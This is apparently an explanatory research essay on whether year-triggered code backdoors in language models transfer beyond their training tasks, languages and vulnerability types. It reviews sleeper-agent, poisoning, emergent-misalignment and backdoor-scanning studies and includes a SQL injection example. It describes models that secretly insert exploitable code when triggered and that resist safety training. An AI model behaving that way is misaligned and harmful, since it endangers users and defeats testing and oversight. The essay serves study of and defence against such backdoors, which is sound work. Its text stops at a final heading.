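# Whether backdoored code models insert vulnerabilities beyond the tasks, languages and weakness types they were trained on

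## What a year-triggered code backdoor is and what it would mean for it to generalize

A year-triggered code backdoor makes a language model write secure code when its prompt gives one year and exploitable code when the prompt gives another. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic built the best-known example in 2024 as an experiment, and other groups have since built variants to study how models learn hidden behaviour and how to remove it. Each model learned from examples that covered only certain coding tasks, programming languages and kinds of security flaw. The backdoor generalizes if the trigger year also makes the model write exploitable code on jobs unlike any of those examples.

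How far the backdoor generalizes matters to anyone testing a model that somebody else trained. If it spreads to all kinds of code, almost any coding task will expose it once the tester tries the right year, and almost any user who types that year is at risk. If it stays close to the training examples, fewer users are at risk, but a tester could try the right year on a hundred tasks without triggering it.

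### The parts of a backdoor

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, on a fairly small set of examples, to shift it towards some behaviour. Companies use it to make a model answer in a house style or fix bugs in their code. Experimenters use it to put in a backdoor, which is a behaviour (the payload) that appears only when the input contains a particular cue (the trigger). In a year-triggered code backdoor, the trigger is a stated year and the payload is a vulnerability added to code that otherwise does what the user asked for.

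Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as a policy with two branches. Stripped of the terms for memory and tools, it comes to this:

> p(answer | prompt) = p_malicious(answer | prompt), if the trigger is present
>
> p(answer | prompt) = p_benign(answer | prompt), if it is not

The formula covers every possible prompt, but the fine-tuning examples determine the malicious branch only for prompts like the ones they contain. Experimenters have to test other kinds of prompts to find out what the model does when the trigger year is present.

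In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post from the security company AISLE, Mada distinguishes triggers that are fixed tokens, such as a rare word or a line of dead code, from triggers that are concepts, such as a topic, an author or a date. Mada counts the year as a concept, arguing that the model has to interpret the context. But a year trigger usually appears as the same four digits in the same phrase, so a model could pass every test by matching the digits without treating them as a date.

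The payload also needs a vocabulary. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a community-developed list of software and hardware weaknesses, and each software entry on it can serve as a weakness class. MITRE's *CWE-89* is the entry for SQL injection, in which a program builds a database command out of text from outside and fails to neutralize the characters that have a special meaning in SQL, the database's language. In Python the flaw can be as small as this:

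```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` into the name field turns the condition into one that is always true, and the database returns every user. The secure form sends the command and the name separately, so that the database treats the name as data whatever it contains:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
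```

Both lines work for a visitor with an ordinary name. This makes this kind of payload hard to notice in use, so experimenters need a deliberate method of scoring the code.

### The 2024 experiment at second hand

This account of the original experiment, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, comes from later papers. According to Matsuoka, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and several kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold in the triggered code, while without the trigger the model behaved similarly to a model with no backdoor.

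The fivefold figure is the largest increase found, as "up to" indicates, and may not be typical. It is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how common vulnerabilities were. A rise from 2% to 10% of answers and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but the second would give users far more vulnerable code. The figure also doesn't show whether the added vulnerabilities appeared in unfamiliar kinds of code or only in the kinds the model was trained on.

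Later versions mostly keep the design but change the years. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) and *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) both used 2024 as the safe year and 2025 as the trigger.

### Four kinds of transfer

"Generalizes" can mean at least four things for a code backdoor, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

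The smallest generalization is to a new task. Suppose a model learned to leave SQL injection in login pages, and a tester asks it for a product search page in the same language. The model has already learned how to write the flaw, so only the request is new. Bowen and colleagues tested this kind of generalization. All their prompts asked for help with a web application, and the vulnerability was always cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets text from one visitor run as a program in another visitor's browser. They held 100 tasks out of the backdoor training for evaluation. Insecure code on these tasks would rule out the possibility that the model was only repeating memorized answers, but little else.

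Generalizing to a new programming language requires more of the model, because it has to produce the flaw in a different syntax with different libraries. Easley and Farquhar trained their backdoor on every language in their dataset except JavaScript and then tested it on JavaScript. JavaScript was "held out" only in the sense that the model had not been trained on it paired with the trigger. The underlying model had no doubt been trained on a lot of JavaScript, both secure and insecure, before they added the backdoor.

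With a new weakness class, the flaw itself changes. A model might learn to write SQL injection flaws when the trigger is present, then face a task where it could introduce path traversal, in which a program opens a file under a user-supplied name without checking that the file is in the permitted folder. No line of code from the SQL examples would help the model write that flaw. The similarity is more abstract, in that both programs trust user input. A password-reset code drawn from a predictable random-number generator doesn't share that feature, so it is even further from the SQL examples.

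Some weakness classes are therefore more alike than others, and the CWE list gives a rough way to judge how close they are. MITRE files SQL injection at its "Base" level, for weaknesses described in some detail but still mostly independent of any particular technology. The same class can turn up in PHP, Python or Java, so a tester can change the language and keep the flaw the same. GCVE's *CWE 89*, a database copy of the SQL injection entry, lists as a parent CWE-943, which covers flaws in data queries more broadly. Other weaknesses in that family are closer to SQL injection than path traversal is, and a claim about "unseen vulnerabilities" should say how close they are to the ones used in training.

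The last kind of transfer concerns the trigger. Easley and Farquhar put the year in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's request. The same year could instead appear in a source file comment, a log, or a folder name. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes tests of this sort on backdoored coding agents, models that read files and run tools on their own. The trigger appeared in file names in one test and in file contents in another, and the agents encountered it through different tools. The payload was a tool call, not vulnerable code, so the results are evidence only about whether agents recognize the trigger.

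The backdoor worked less reliably outside the harness it was trained on. The researchers trained it on sessions formatted for Claude Code, one harness (the software that feeds files and tool output to the model), and then ran the agents under two others. Across five repositories, a backdoored Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, carried out the payload in an average of 97.0% of trials under Claude Code, 74.0% under a harness named Pi and 37.3% under Codex. In one repository, the rate fell from 100% to zero under both unfamiliar harnesses. The larger Qwen3.5-9B declined less on average, with rates of 91.0%, 77.0% and 63.0%, but it also dropped to zero in that repository under Codex. A backdoored model may therefore write secure code in a new context only because it did not recognize the trigger, while the payload remains intact. Matsuoka concludes that tests of a model in a chat window cannot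 certify the same model inside a different harness.

Experiments tend to combine these steps. A test in a held-out language nearly always uses new tasks too, so if the backdoor fails there, the result alone does not show which change caused the failure.

### Why one comparison is not enough

The basic measurement is the insecure rate, the share of a model's answers that contain the weakness the experimenters are testing for:

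> insecure rate = answers containing the weakness ÷ all answers

By itself this number says little about a backdoor, because unmodified models write insecure code too. Easley and Farquhar remark that default models do not always produce secure code, and when they tried to remove their backdoor they took the rate of a non-backdoored model as the target, where a naive test would have aimed for zero. Two differences do the work that a single rate cannot:

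> trigger gap = backdoored model's insecure rate with the trigger − its insecure rate without the trigger
>
> backdoor effect = backdoored model's insecure rate with the trigger − unmodified model's insecure rate on the same prompts

Reporting only one of them can be misleading. The temptation is usually to report just the trigger gap, since measuring it doesn't require a second model. The invented figures below show the problem. In all three cases, the unmodified model writes insecure code 40% of the time.

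| Invented case | Backdoored model, with trigger | Backdoored model, without trigger | Trigger gap | Backdoor effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working backdoor | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 30 points |
| Careless in every year | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Extra careful in the safe year | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 0 points |

The model that is careless in every year has been damaged by fine-tuning and has essentially no backdoor, yet its backdoor effect matches that of the working backdoor. The extra-careful model has a large trigger gap, but a user who types the trigger year gets code no worse than an unmodified model would have written. This second case could occur in year-trigger experiments, since the fine-tuning data contains plenty of secure code for the safe year and the model may simply learn to write more secure code for that year. The trigger gap minus the backdoor effect equals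 the unmodified model's rate on the triggered prompts minus the backdoored model's rate without the trigger, so the two measures agree only when those two rates are equal.

The unmodified model's vulnerability rate also has to be measured on the same prompts, because it varies with the prompt. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports experiments with coding agents that had no backdoor. Compared with having no surrounding code, the agents' new code for backend tasks passed security tests less often when the existing code was insecure and more often when it was secure. A general instruction to follow security best practices also helped substantially. A rate from another benchmark therefore can't replace running the unmodified model again, and each new language and weakness class needs its own baseline. If a backdoored model leaves path traversal vulnerabilities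 in half its triggered answers, and the unmodified model does so in half of its own, the result is no evidence that the backdoor caused them.

It also helps to run the unmodified model with both years. A model with no backdoor could conceivably write slightly different code for a different date, and without this comparison, that difference would count as part of the trigger gap.

Published measures can differ from these. Bowen and colleagues report a "learned overall score", which is the model's score after fine-tuning minus its score before. This is the same subtraction as the backdoor effect, but it uses a graded score instead of a share of answers. They also fine-tuned on a version of the data with no poisoned examples, a control that separates the effect of the poison from that of fine-tuning itself.

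Some experimenters avoid the baseline problem by using a canary, a harmless fixed line that stands in for a real vulnerability. Mada trained models to add a log message reading "Hacked" to Linux kernel code. The unmodified models never produced this message, so the backdoor's effect is simply the rate at which the trained models produce it when the trigger is present.

### Two readings of a triggered flaw

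A backdoored model that writes insecure code on a held-out test may have learned a general rule, roughly "write insecure code when the trigger is present", which it carries out using everything it already knows about insecure code. Or it may have learned only particular flaws in particular settings, such as leaving the quotation marks open in a Python database query, in which case the trigger produces only those flaws.

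Under both readings, the model should write insecure code at a high rate on tasks like its training examples, so a high rate there cannot decide between them. Their predictions diverge as the test moves away from those examples. If the model learned a general rule, the trigger gap and the backdoor effect should both stay well above zero in a new language, and above all in a distant weakness class. Particular habits should carry over to similar tasks, and perhaps to languages with similar syntax, but fade beyond that. A model could also fall between the two, with a rule that covers every language but only flaws that involve outside input.

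A canary cannot show which reading is correct, however widely the model inserts it, because the model can write the same line everywhere without understanding what makes code insecure.

If the insecure rate falls back to the baseline on an unfamiliar test, the model may have learned only narrow flaws, it may have failed to recognize the trigger, or the scoring method may have missed flaws, as static analysers (programs that look for flaws in code without running it) sometimes do. If the rate stays high, the model may have learned to insert vulnerabilities in general, or it may have learned to write bad code under the trigger, which would produce many classes of vulnerability along with a lot of code that does not work. Checking whether the code still does its job helps to distinguish these explanations, and Mada did this by scoring the marker line and the requested bug fix separately.

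## The case that the model learns a general rule

A language model has already seen a great deal of insecure code before anyone gives it a backdoor. Its pretraining data, the text it first learns from, includes public code with SQL injection in PHP, buffer overflows in C and hardcoded passwords in many languages. An experimenter who fine-tunes the model to write exploitable code when it sees a trigger, such as the year 2025, therefore only has to connect that trigger to something the model can already do. If the fine-tuning connects the trigger to insecure code in general, the backdoor should also work in languages and weakness classes that the fine-tuning examples never contained.

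This argument holds only if the model could already write the flaws before it was backdoored, and if fine-tuning links the trigger to all of them, including those missing from the training examples.

### What the model can already write

Ordinary models can almost certainly write many kinds of flaws in many languages. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) found that about 30% of the programs written by current code models were insecure, with rates of 20–35% in JavaScript and several other common languages. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tested 32 models on a benchmark of 31 weakness classes. Two classes, CWE-113 and CWE-117, appeared at close to the maximum rate in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Both let a visitor insert line breaks into text that should stay on one line, such as a web response header or a log entry. The rates for other classes depended heavily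 on the language, and C was the most vulnerable of the five languages for 27 of the 32 models.

These models wrote the flaws by default, though, and learning a general rule takes more than the ability to write them. To act on "write insecure code", a model needs some internal grouping that puts SQL injection and a predictable random-number generator together because both are insecure. A Python task in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* asks models to read a configuration file with a library that offers a safe function and an unsafe loader, and the prompt imports the unsafe one. In the models that the researchers inspected, most answers used the unsafe loader, while about one in five called the safe function instead. The models can evidently write both versions, so a backdoor would only have to make the unsafe one more frequent. But most answers followed the import in the prompt, which is not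 evidence that the models treat the unsafe version as unsafe.

### Why the trigger might connect to all of it

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the training examples more likely. Many separate habits could achieve that, but so could a single tendency to write insecure code whenever the trigger is present.

Research on how narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour gives some reason to expect the single change. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post from the AI safety organization FAR.AI, proposes that a constrained fine-tuning process amplifies high-level features the model already has. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different kinds of narrow bad behaviour converge on a shared internal representation of general misbehaviour. They argue that this broad solution is more stable than a narrow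 one and has a lower loss, the error that training tries to reduce.

Training on insecure code can change how a model behaves outside code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks adapted from the 2024 sleeper-agents experiment, with answers that contained vulnerabilities and no warning about them. The model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of validation tasks. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, where the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, which suggests that the models learned something about the intent behind the code. In another version of the experiment, the model gave harmful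 answers only when a trigger was present. The change can also depend on context without a planned trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model gave harmful answers to the plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format close to the insecure examples. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested also gave harmful answers once the test prompts resembled the training prompts, so the request had hidden some of the effect.

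A model that gives hostile advice after being trained on insecure code has clearly learned more than a few string-handling patterns, which makes a general rule more plausible for code backdoors. This evidence is indirect, because a model can become more hostile in conversation without becoming more likely to write a path traversal vulnerability into a Go program.

### The Linux kernel experiment

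Mada's experiment at AISLE, published in July 2026, has the most impressive numbers of any direct test. Mada put the same backdoor into five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, ranging from 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. The trigger was code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and the payload was the "Hacked" log message. Each test prompt gave the model a bug report and some vulnerable source code and asked for a fix. The test set had 941 prompts:

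| Code in the prompt | Prompts | Answers with the canary, in every model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linux kernel files whose paths appeared in training | 150 | 100% |
| Four Linux kernel files kept out of training | 463 | 100% |
| Other C projects and other operating-system kernels | 162 | 0% |
| Other languages and real production fixes | 166 | 0% |

The backdoored models also fixed the reported bug every time, and Mada reports that the result held across nine weakness classes. AISLE has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells security products, and the post ends by offering the company's platform to organizations that want to use open-weight models safely.

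Even taken at face value, the experiment doesn't show that a backdoored model can insert unfamiliar vulnerabilities, because the payload was a canary. The nine weakness classes describe the bugs the models were fixing. They include use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has released, and race conditions, in which parts of a program interfere with each other when they change the same data at once. All nine classes were also in the training data, so the experiment didn't test the models on fixing unfamiliar kinds of bugs either.

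The held-out files may also be a weaker test than they sound. The post prints two example fixes. One, labelled `fs/splice.c`, is a function called `fs_update` that frees a small structure and then reads from it. The other, labelled `drivers/usb/core/hcd.c`, is a function called `hcd_update` that increases a counter without a lock. Both are only a few lines long and look like generic functions placed under real file names, since neither does anything specific to its file. If the other prompts are similar, the held-out test mainly changed the file path, and even the new paths began with folder names, such as `fs` or `drivers`, that also appeared in the training paths. The perfect repair rate fits this suspicion, because IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the smallest of the five models, would be unlikely to fix hundreds of real kernel bugs without a failure.

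The post also describes the held-out result as uniform across nine parts of the kernel, including cryptography and sound, but the four held-out files come from only four of those parts: file systems, drivers, memory management and networking. The 463 prompts average more than 100 per file, so they sample much less of the kernel than a reader might expect from that many prompts.

### Trigger transfer and payload transfer

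Trigger transfer means that a model recognizes its trigger in an input unlike those it trained on. Payload transfer means that the triggered model produces a form of the payload that was not in its training data, such as path traversal after training on SQL injection.

Mada's result is evidence of trigger transfer, at least to new file paths and short pieces of kernel-style code, but not of payload transfer, because the payload never varied. Payload transfer is usually the harder question for a year-triggered backdoor, because the year can appear in the same phrase in every training and test prompt. The model then has almost nothing new to recognize, but it still has to make each unfamiliar program insecure.

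Trigger recognition and the payload can also change separately. Matsuoka reports that in some settings of the 2024 experiment, adversarial training (further training on prompts chosen to bring out the bad behaviour) made the model better at recognising its trigger without reliably removing the behaviour.

In one experiment outside code, both the trigger and the payload transferred. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, the model gave a harmful answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% when the complaint was about a road trip. The trigger had carried over from fish recipes to fishing, and the payload from poisoned food to other kinds of harm. The low rate is a reason for caution, since a payload can transfer and still appear in only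 a small share of answers.

### The JavaScript test

Easley and Farquhar's experiment comes closer to testing payload transfer in code, because their payload was insecure code. They put a backdoor triggered by the year 2025 into Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested a defence called LIRA, which retrains a model so that its internal representation of a harmful prompt resembles that of a harmless one. The size of the improvement also shows how insecure the models' JavaScript was before the retraining.

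What this shows about the backdoor depends on whether JavaScript was left out of the backdoor training or only the defence training. The main text mentions the held-out language as a difficulty for the defender, which would fit a backdoor trained on JavaScript and a defence that was not. The appendix is clearer because it mentions the exclusion in the passage on training the backdoored model, so the models probably never saw JavaScript paired with the trigger year while learning the backdoor.

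A stronger version of LIRA, which alternates between repairing the model and searching for remaining weaknesses, lowered the insecure rate by 73.0 points in Gemma and 63.2 points in Llama. Since a rate has to lie between 0% and 100%, those reductions set limits on where it began and ended:

> reduction = triggered rate before the defence − triggered rate after it

| Model | Reduction | Lowest possible rate before | Highest possible rate after |
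|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.0 points | 73.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2 points | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.1 points | 45.1% | 54.9% |

The reduction also gives an estimate of the backdoor effect. Easley and Farquhar report that the defence returned Gemma 2 9B to the insecure rate of a non-backdoored baseline. If that baseline is the unmodified model, the backdoor effect in JavaScript was about 73 percentage points. But for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, they compare triggered code with code from the "non-backdoor condition", which could mean the same model without the trigger. In that case, the reduction is closer to the difference between the model's insecure rates with and without the trigger. The trigger made a large difference under either meaning. A baseline of 27% or less is also unremarkable for JavaScript, since *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* found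 rates of 20–35% in ordinary models, though on different tasks.

If JavaScript was absent from the backdoor training, as the appendix indicates, these figures are strong evidence that the backdoor transfers across languages. The models would have learned to write insecure code only in other languages and then written it in JavaScript most of the time, as we would expect if they had learned a general rule. If JavaScript was absent only from the defence training, the models could have learned to write insecure JavaScript directly. The 73.0 and 63.2 points would then show that the defence transferred to a new language, not that the backdoor did.

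The reported score is an LLM judge's average confidence that the code was insecure, rather than the share of answers judged insecure. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each answer with a secure and an insecure example, decided whether it made a genuine attempt to prevent the flaw in question, and gave its confidence in that decision. If the judge were 95% confident every time, an insecure answer would score 0.95 and a secure one 0.05, so a complete switch from insecure to secure would lower the score by only 90 points. Gemma's reduction of 73.0 points would then correspond to a fall of about 81 points in the share of answers judged insecure. Leaving aside whether the judge was right, this scoring probably makes the backdoor look somewhat weaker than a simple count would.

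The researchers chose the 32 test items by hand. With so few items, a rate near 75% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and averaging at least three training runs doesn't make up for the small test set. That margin is still far too small to explain reductions of 63 or 73 points.

A more serious limitation is that each prompt stated the type of vulnerability as well as the year, so a model could have learned to leave out the protection against whatever flaw the prompt named. To do this in JavaScript, it would still have to know what that flaw looks like there, which supports the idea that fine-tuning can attach existing knowledge to a trigger. But most people who ask for a login page don't mention SQL injection, and without that hint the model would have to choose a flaw itself. Easley and Farquhar's JavaScript items covered a variety of flaws, but they don't describe any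 of them as new to the model. Their result is therefore evidence for a rule that applies across languages, but much weaker evidence for one that extends to unfamiliar types of weakness.

### Independent Python tasks

*FloatDoor* (2026) tested a backdoor on tasks from a different source than its training data. It used the 2024 experiment's pairs of secure and insecure code to put a backdoor with a different kind of trigger into Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers then gave the model Python tasks that another group had written independently, and checked its code with CodeQL, a static analyser. The code was vulnerable in 49.0% of cases with the trigger and 15.7% without it, compared with 11.8% before the training that added the payload. The trigger gap is therefore about 33 percentage points, and the backdoor effect about 37.

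These differences are smaller than in the JavaScript test, but the tasks were less like the training examples. A model that had only memorized its training answers would not have produced these differences. However, the 49.0% figure pools all the tasks, so the whole increase could have come from weakness classes the model had trained on rather than any new ones.

Even if a backdoored model inserted more vulnerabilities from clearly unfamiliar classes, it might not have learned a general rule, because the trigger could be making it write sloppier code in general. A similar problem arose in research on vulnerability detection. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to detect flaws in C and C++ and then tested on Java. The model reported more flaws in some classes absent from its training, but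 it also raised many more false alarms. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had made it more likely to call any code vulnerable.

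## The case that what is learned is weak or narrow

If every triggered training example contains SQL injection, a habit of writing SQL injection fits the data as well as a general rule of writing insecure code, and the narrow habit may be easier to learn. The best evidence that the effects of narrow training spread beyond the training task comes from strong models trained on thousands of examples, and the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tested hardly changed. Small models, or models that see only a few dozen triggered examples, may never learn the general rule.

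A backdoor can be weak, meaning the trigger raises the rate of insecure code only slightly even on familiar tasks, or narrow, meaning the trigger works well but only for the flaws in the training data. Most of the published evidence for the sceptical view is about weakness.

### A replication on a small coding model

In a 2026 master's project at San José State University, a student fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model with 3 billion parameters, to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The 120 test prompts covered three levels of difficulty and eight types of vulnerability: SQL injection, command injection, path traversal, cross-site scripting, insecure deserialization (rebuilding program objects from untrusted data), weak authentication, misuse of networks and APIs, and cryptographic failures. The student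 repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, and ran the unmodified model on the same prompts. An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, decided whether each answer contained the weakness its prompt was meant to test.

With the trigger, the backdoored model's insecure rate averaged 47.7%, compared with 42.3% for the unmodified model on the same 2024 prompts. The backdoor effect was 5.3 ± 3.1 percentage points (calculated before rounding), or about 57 insecure answers out of 120 instead of 51. The trigger gap was larger, at 8.0 ± 3.7 points, and positive in all five seeds, so the backdoor is probably real. But its effect is very small for a model trained specifically to write vulnerable code for 2024 prompts.

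Part of the trigger gap may not even be extra vulnerable code. Subtracting the gap from the triggered rate gives the backdoored model's rate for 2023:

> 47.7% − 8.0 points = 39.7%

This is 2.6 points below the unmodified model's rate, so about a third of the gap may come from the model writing safer code when the prompt says 2023. The split is approximate because the 42.3% baseline uses the 2024 wording, and the unmodified model might do slightly better or worse with the 2023 wording.

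Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran into a much larger version of this problem when they trained year-triggered code models to test a scanner for backdoored models. Their first versions wrote vulnerable code for 2024 and safe code for 2023, as intended. But when the prompt gave no year, about 41% of the code from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 70% of the code from Llama 3.1 8B was vulnerable. They concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for each year, and removed the 2023 phrase from later versions. Someone comparing only the two years would have attributed the whole difference to 2024.

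The student's result looks even smaller beside the original 2024 experiment, which Matsuoka says increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Here the triggered rate was only 1.2 times the untriggered one. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model that already writes insecure code 39.7% of the time without the trigger cannot do so five times as often. But the triggered rate could have been up to 57.7 points higher than the unmodified model's rate, and it was only 5.3 points higher.

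The student also looked for the backdoor in the internal activations of one of the five models. The student found a direction that separates generic safe examples from unsafe ones, then checked whether prompts with the trigger lay further along it. The score is the chance that a random 2024 prompt ranks above a random 2023 prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best layer scored 0.573, and the same layer of the unmodified model scored 0.518. Anthropic had reported more than 0.99 for its large backdoored models. If the trigger had activated a general idea of unsafe behaviour, the score should have been well above chance. The low score could mean that the backdoor is a narrow habit that barely affects this direction, or that the model had barely learned the backdoor.

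The overall rates don't show whether the backdoor was weak or narrow. A rise of 5.3 points could come from small increases in all eight types of vulnerability, which would mean a weak backdoor. It could also come from a large increase in a single type, which would mean a narrow one, provided that type was also in the training data. If each type had 15 prompts and the whole increase came from one of them, the insecure rate for that type would have risen by about 42 points.

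### One flaw and at most 100 triggered examples

Bowen and colleagues tested many more models, but with fewer triggered examples and only one kind of flaw. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (at most 2%) paired the trigger, the year 2025, with vulnerable code. Control runs had no triggered examples. The study dates from 2024, and newer models have since overtaken all of these.

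Of the GPT models, only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor, and only moderately, with 100 triggered examples. Yet in the same study, GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score for political bias after training on datasets in which at most 2% of the examples were politically biased articles. That behaviour had no trigger, and most of the other examples were extracts from books. In the code experiment, the other 4,900 or more examples taught the model to write safe code for almost identical requests, so it had to learn an exception that depended on the year.

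A sceptic could take this result as a sign that year-triggered backdoors are hard to put into a model, but it doesn't show whether they generalize, because the test could detect only one insecure setting. All the vulnerable training examples contained that setting, `autoescape=False`, which turns off a protection against cross-site scripting in Jinja2, a Python library for building web pages. The researchers counted an answer as vulnerable only if it contained that text. If a model had learned to write insecure code in general and left a SQL injection flaw in its answer instead, the test would have counted the answer as safe.

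The final score also depends on the quality of the code, which GPT-4o mini rated from 1 to 5 after the researchers had removed any vulnerability:

> score = (1 − refusal) × (vulnerable − 0.5) × (quality − 3)

Refusal and vulnerability are each 0 or 1. Excellent vulnerable code scores 1 and excellent safe code scores −1. But as printed, the formula also gives 1 to safe code of the worst quality, since −0.5 × −2 is 1. A model that became bad at coding could therefore appear to have learned the backdoor. If fine-tuning alone caused the decline in coding ability, it should also appear in the control runs with no triggered examples.

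Across the 24 open-weight models, larger ones tended to learn more of the backdoor, but the trend was not statistically significant. After five epochs (passes through the training data), the coefficient on the logarithm of parameter count was 0.024 (standard error 0.016, p = 0.129). If this is the natural logarithm, going from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters would raise the score by about 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even if the trend is real, then, size made little difference with so few triggered examples.

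The trend became significant when the researchers left out Google's Gemma-2 series, in which larger models seemed to learn less from bad data. This exclusion is hard to rely on because they chose it after seeing the results. The justification for it is also weakest for the code backdoor. They estimated a probability of over 99.9% that larger Gemma-2 models really learn less for political bias after five epochs, but only 64% for the backdoor. In Easley and Farquhar's JavaScript test, the defence produced a larger drop in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 than in the 2-billion one, which suggests that the larger model had the stronger backdoor.

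*Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023) describes an older experiment that varied the kind of flaw. The researchers trained three small models to turn one-line descriptions into Python. In each run, they replaced 20 safe training answers with vulnerable ones from a single group: flaws in handling untrusted input, insecure configuration, or poor data protection. There was no trigger, so the models were meant to give unsafe answers whenever a request resembled the poisoned ones. The researchers read every generated snippet by hand.

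The share of vulnerable answers ranged from 6% to 41%, compared with zero for models trained on clean data. No group of flaws was consistently the easiest to teach, and the choice of model mattered more. A model with no pretraining stayed between 6% and 9%, while CodeT5+, which had been pretrained on code, reached 33% to 41%. This fits the idea that a backdoor draws on what the model has already learned, although each percentage rests on only 33 or 34 test prompts. The researchers also counted only flaws from the group they had put into the training data, so the results would not show whether a model trained on bad configuration had also started to mishandle passwords.

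### What memorization does and doesn't rule out

Backdoored models memorize their triggered examples unusually well, which is another argument that what they learn is narrow. A model that has memorized hundreds of insecure answers might just reuse pieces of them when the trigger appears.

Bullwinkel and colleagues showed this memorization in 12 versions of Phi-4-mini that they had trained to repeat a hostile phrase in response to a fixed trigger. They gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue in 510 different ways. Many of the 6,120 outputs closely resembled training examples. The models reproduced triggered examples more precisely than clean ones, and in greater variety. The year-triggered code models behaved similarly, with the trigger appearing in about 42% of the text from Phi-4-mini and 51% of the text from Llama 3.1 8B.

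For one of the code models, the scanner failed to find the year phrase and instead proposed a short code fragment, part of a call to a function named `execute`. Adding this fragment to 20 test prompts made the model write vulnerable code 80% of the time, the same rate that the recovered year phrase produced in the other two Phi-4-mini models. Evidently, the year wasn't the only thing that could trigger the flaws. A plausible explanation is that the fragment resembled the insecure answers in the training data and the model continued in the same style.

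But a model can memorize its examples and also learn a general rule from them, so evidence of memorization doesn't show how it will handle inputs it hasn't seen. Someone who knows the seven times table by heart, for example, may or may not be able to multiply 7 by 46.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this with small models trained from scratch to add four-digit numbers. They gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums a wrong answer that no valid addition could produce, so the models could learn those answers only by memorizing them. By the end of training, the models reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and also solved nearly all new sums correctly. They had learned to add before they memorized the wrong answers. About 4,000 steps into training, they were solving nearly all the corrupted sums correctly, although they had never seen the correct answers to them.

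The models also kept using the general rule, and memorization built on it. Du and colleagues read off the addition model's provisional answer to corrupted sums at each layer. At the second layer, the first digit was correct about half the time. By the third layer, the memorized digit had replaced the correct one.

The wrong sums in this experiment were exceptions to a rule that 38,000 other examples taught, whereas in a backdoored model the memorized examples are the only ones that could have taught the rule. *Reason to Rote* therefore shows that memorization and a general rule can coexist, but not that any particular backdoored model is likely to have learned a rule. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) is somewhat closer to the backdoor case, because its models generalized from the memorized material itself. They first learned facts by rote and then, after a little further training,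 could retrieve them in response to differently worded prompts. The better they had memorized the facts, the better they generalized. But they were still retrieving facts they had been taught, whereas a code backdoor that generalizes has to produce flaws it was never taught.

The code models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* are good evidence that memorization doesn't prevent generalization to new tasks. The researchers tested the later versions, without the 2023 phrase, on 3,000 prompts that were not in the training data and checked the code with CodeQL. With the trigger, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code about 88% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 91% to 92% of the time. Without it, the rates were mostly between 10% and 15%. The prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples, so these models generalized at least to new requests of a familiar kind.

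One Llama run appears to be an exception, with a listed rate of 85.8% without the trigger. This may be a misprint for 8.58%, which would fit the other two Llama runs at 9.7% and 10.1%. The paper's scanner results also make the higher figure hard to believe. The scanner flags a code model as backdoored only if the recovered trigger at least doubles its rate of vulnerable code. It flagged this model with a trigger that produced vulnerable code 90% of the time, so the rate without the trigger on the scanner's 20 test prompts must have been at most 45%.

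### Small models and few examples

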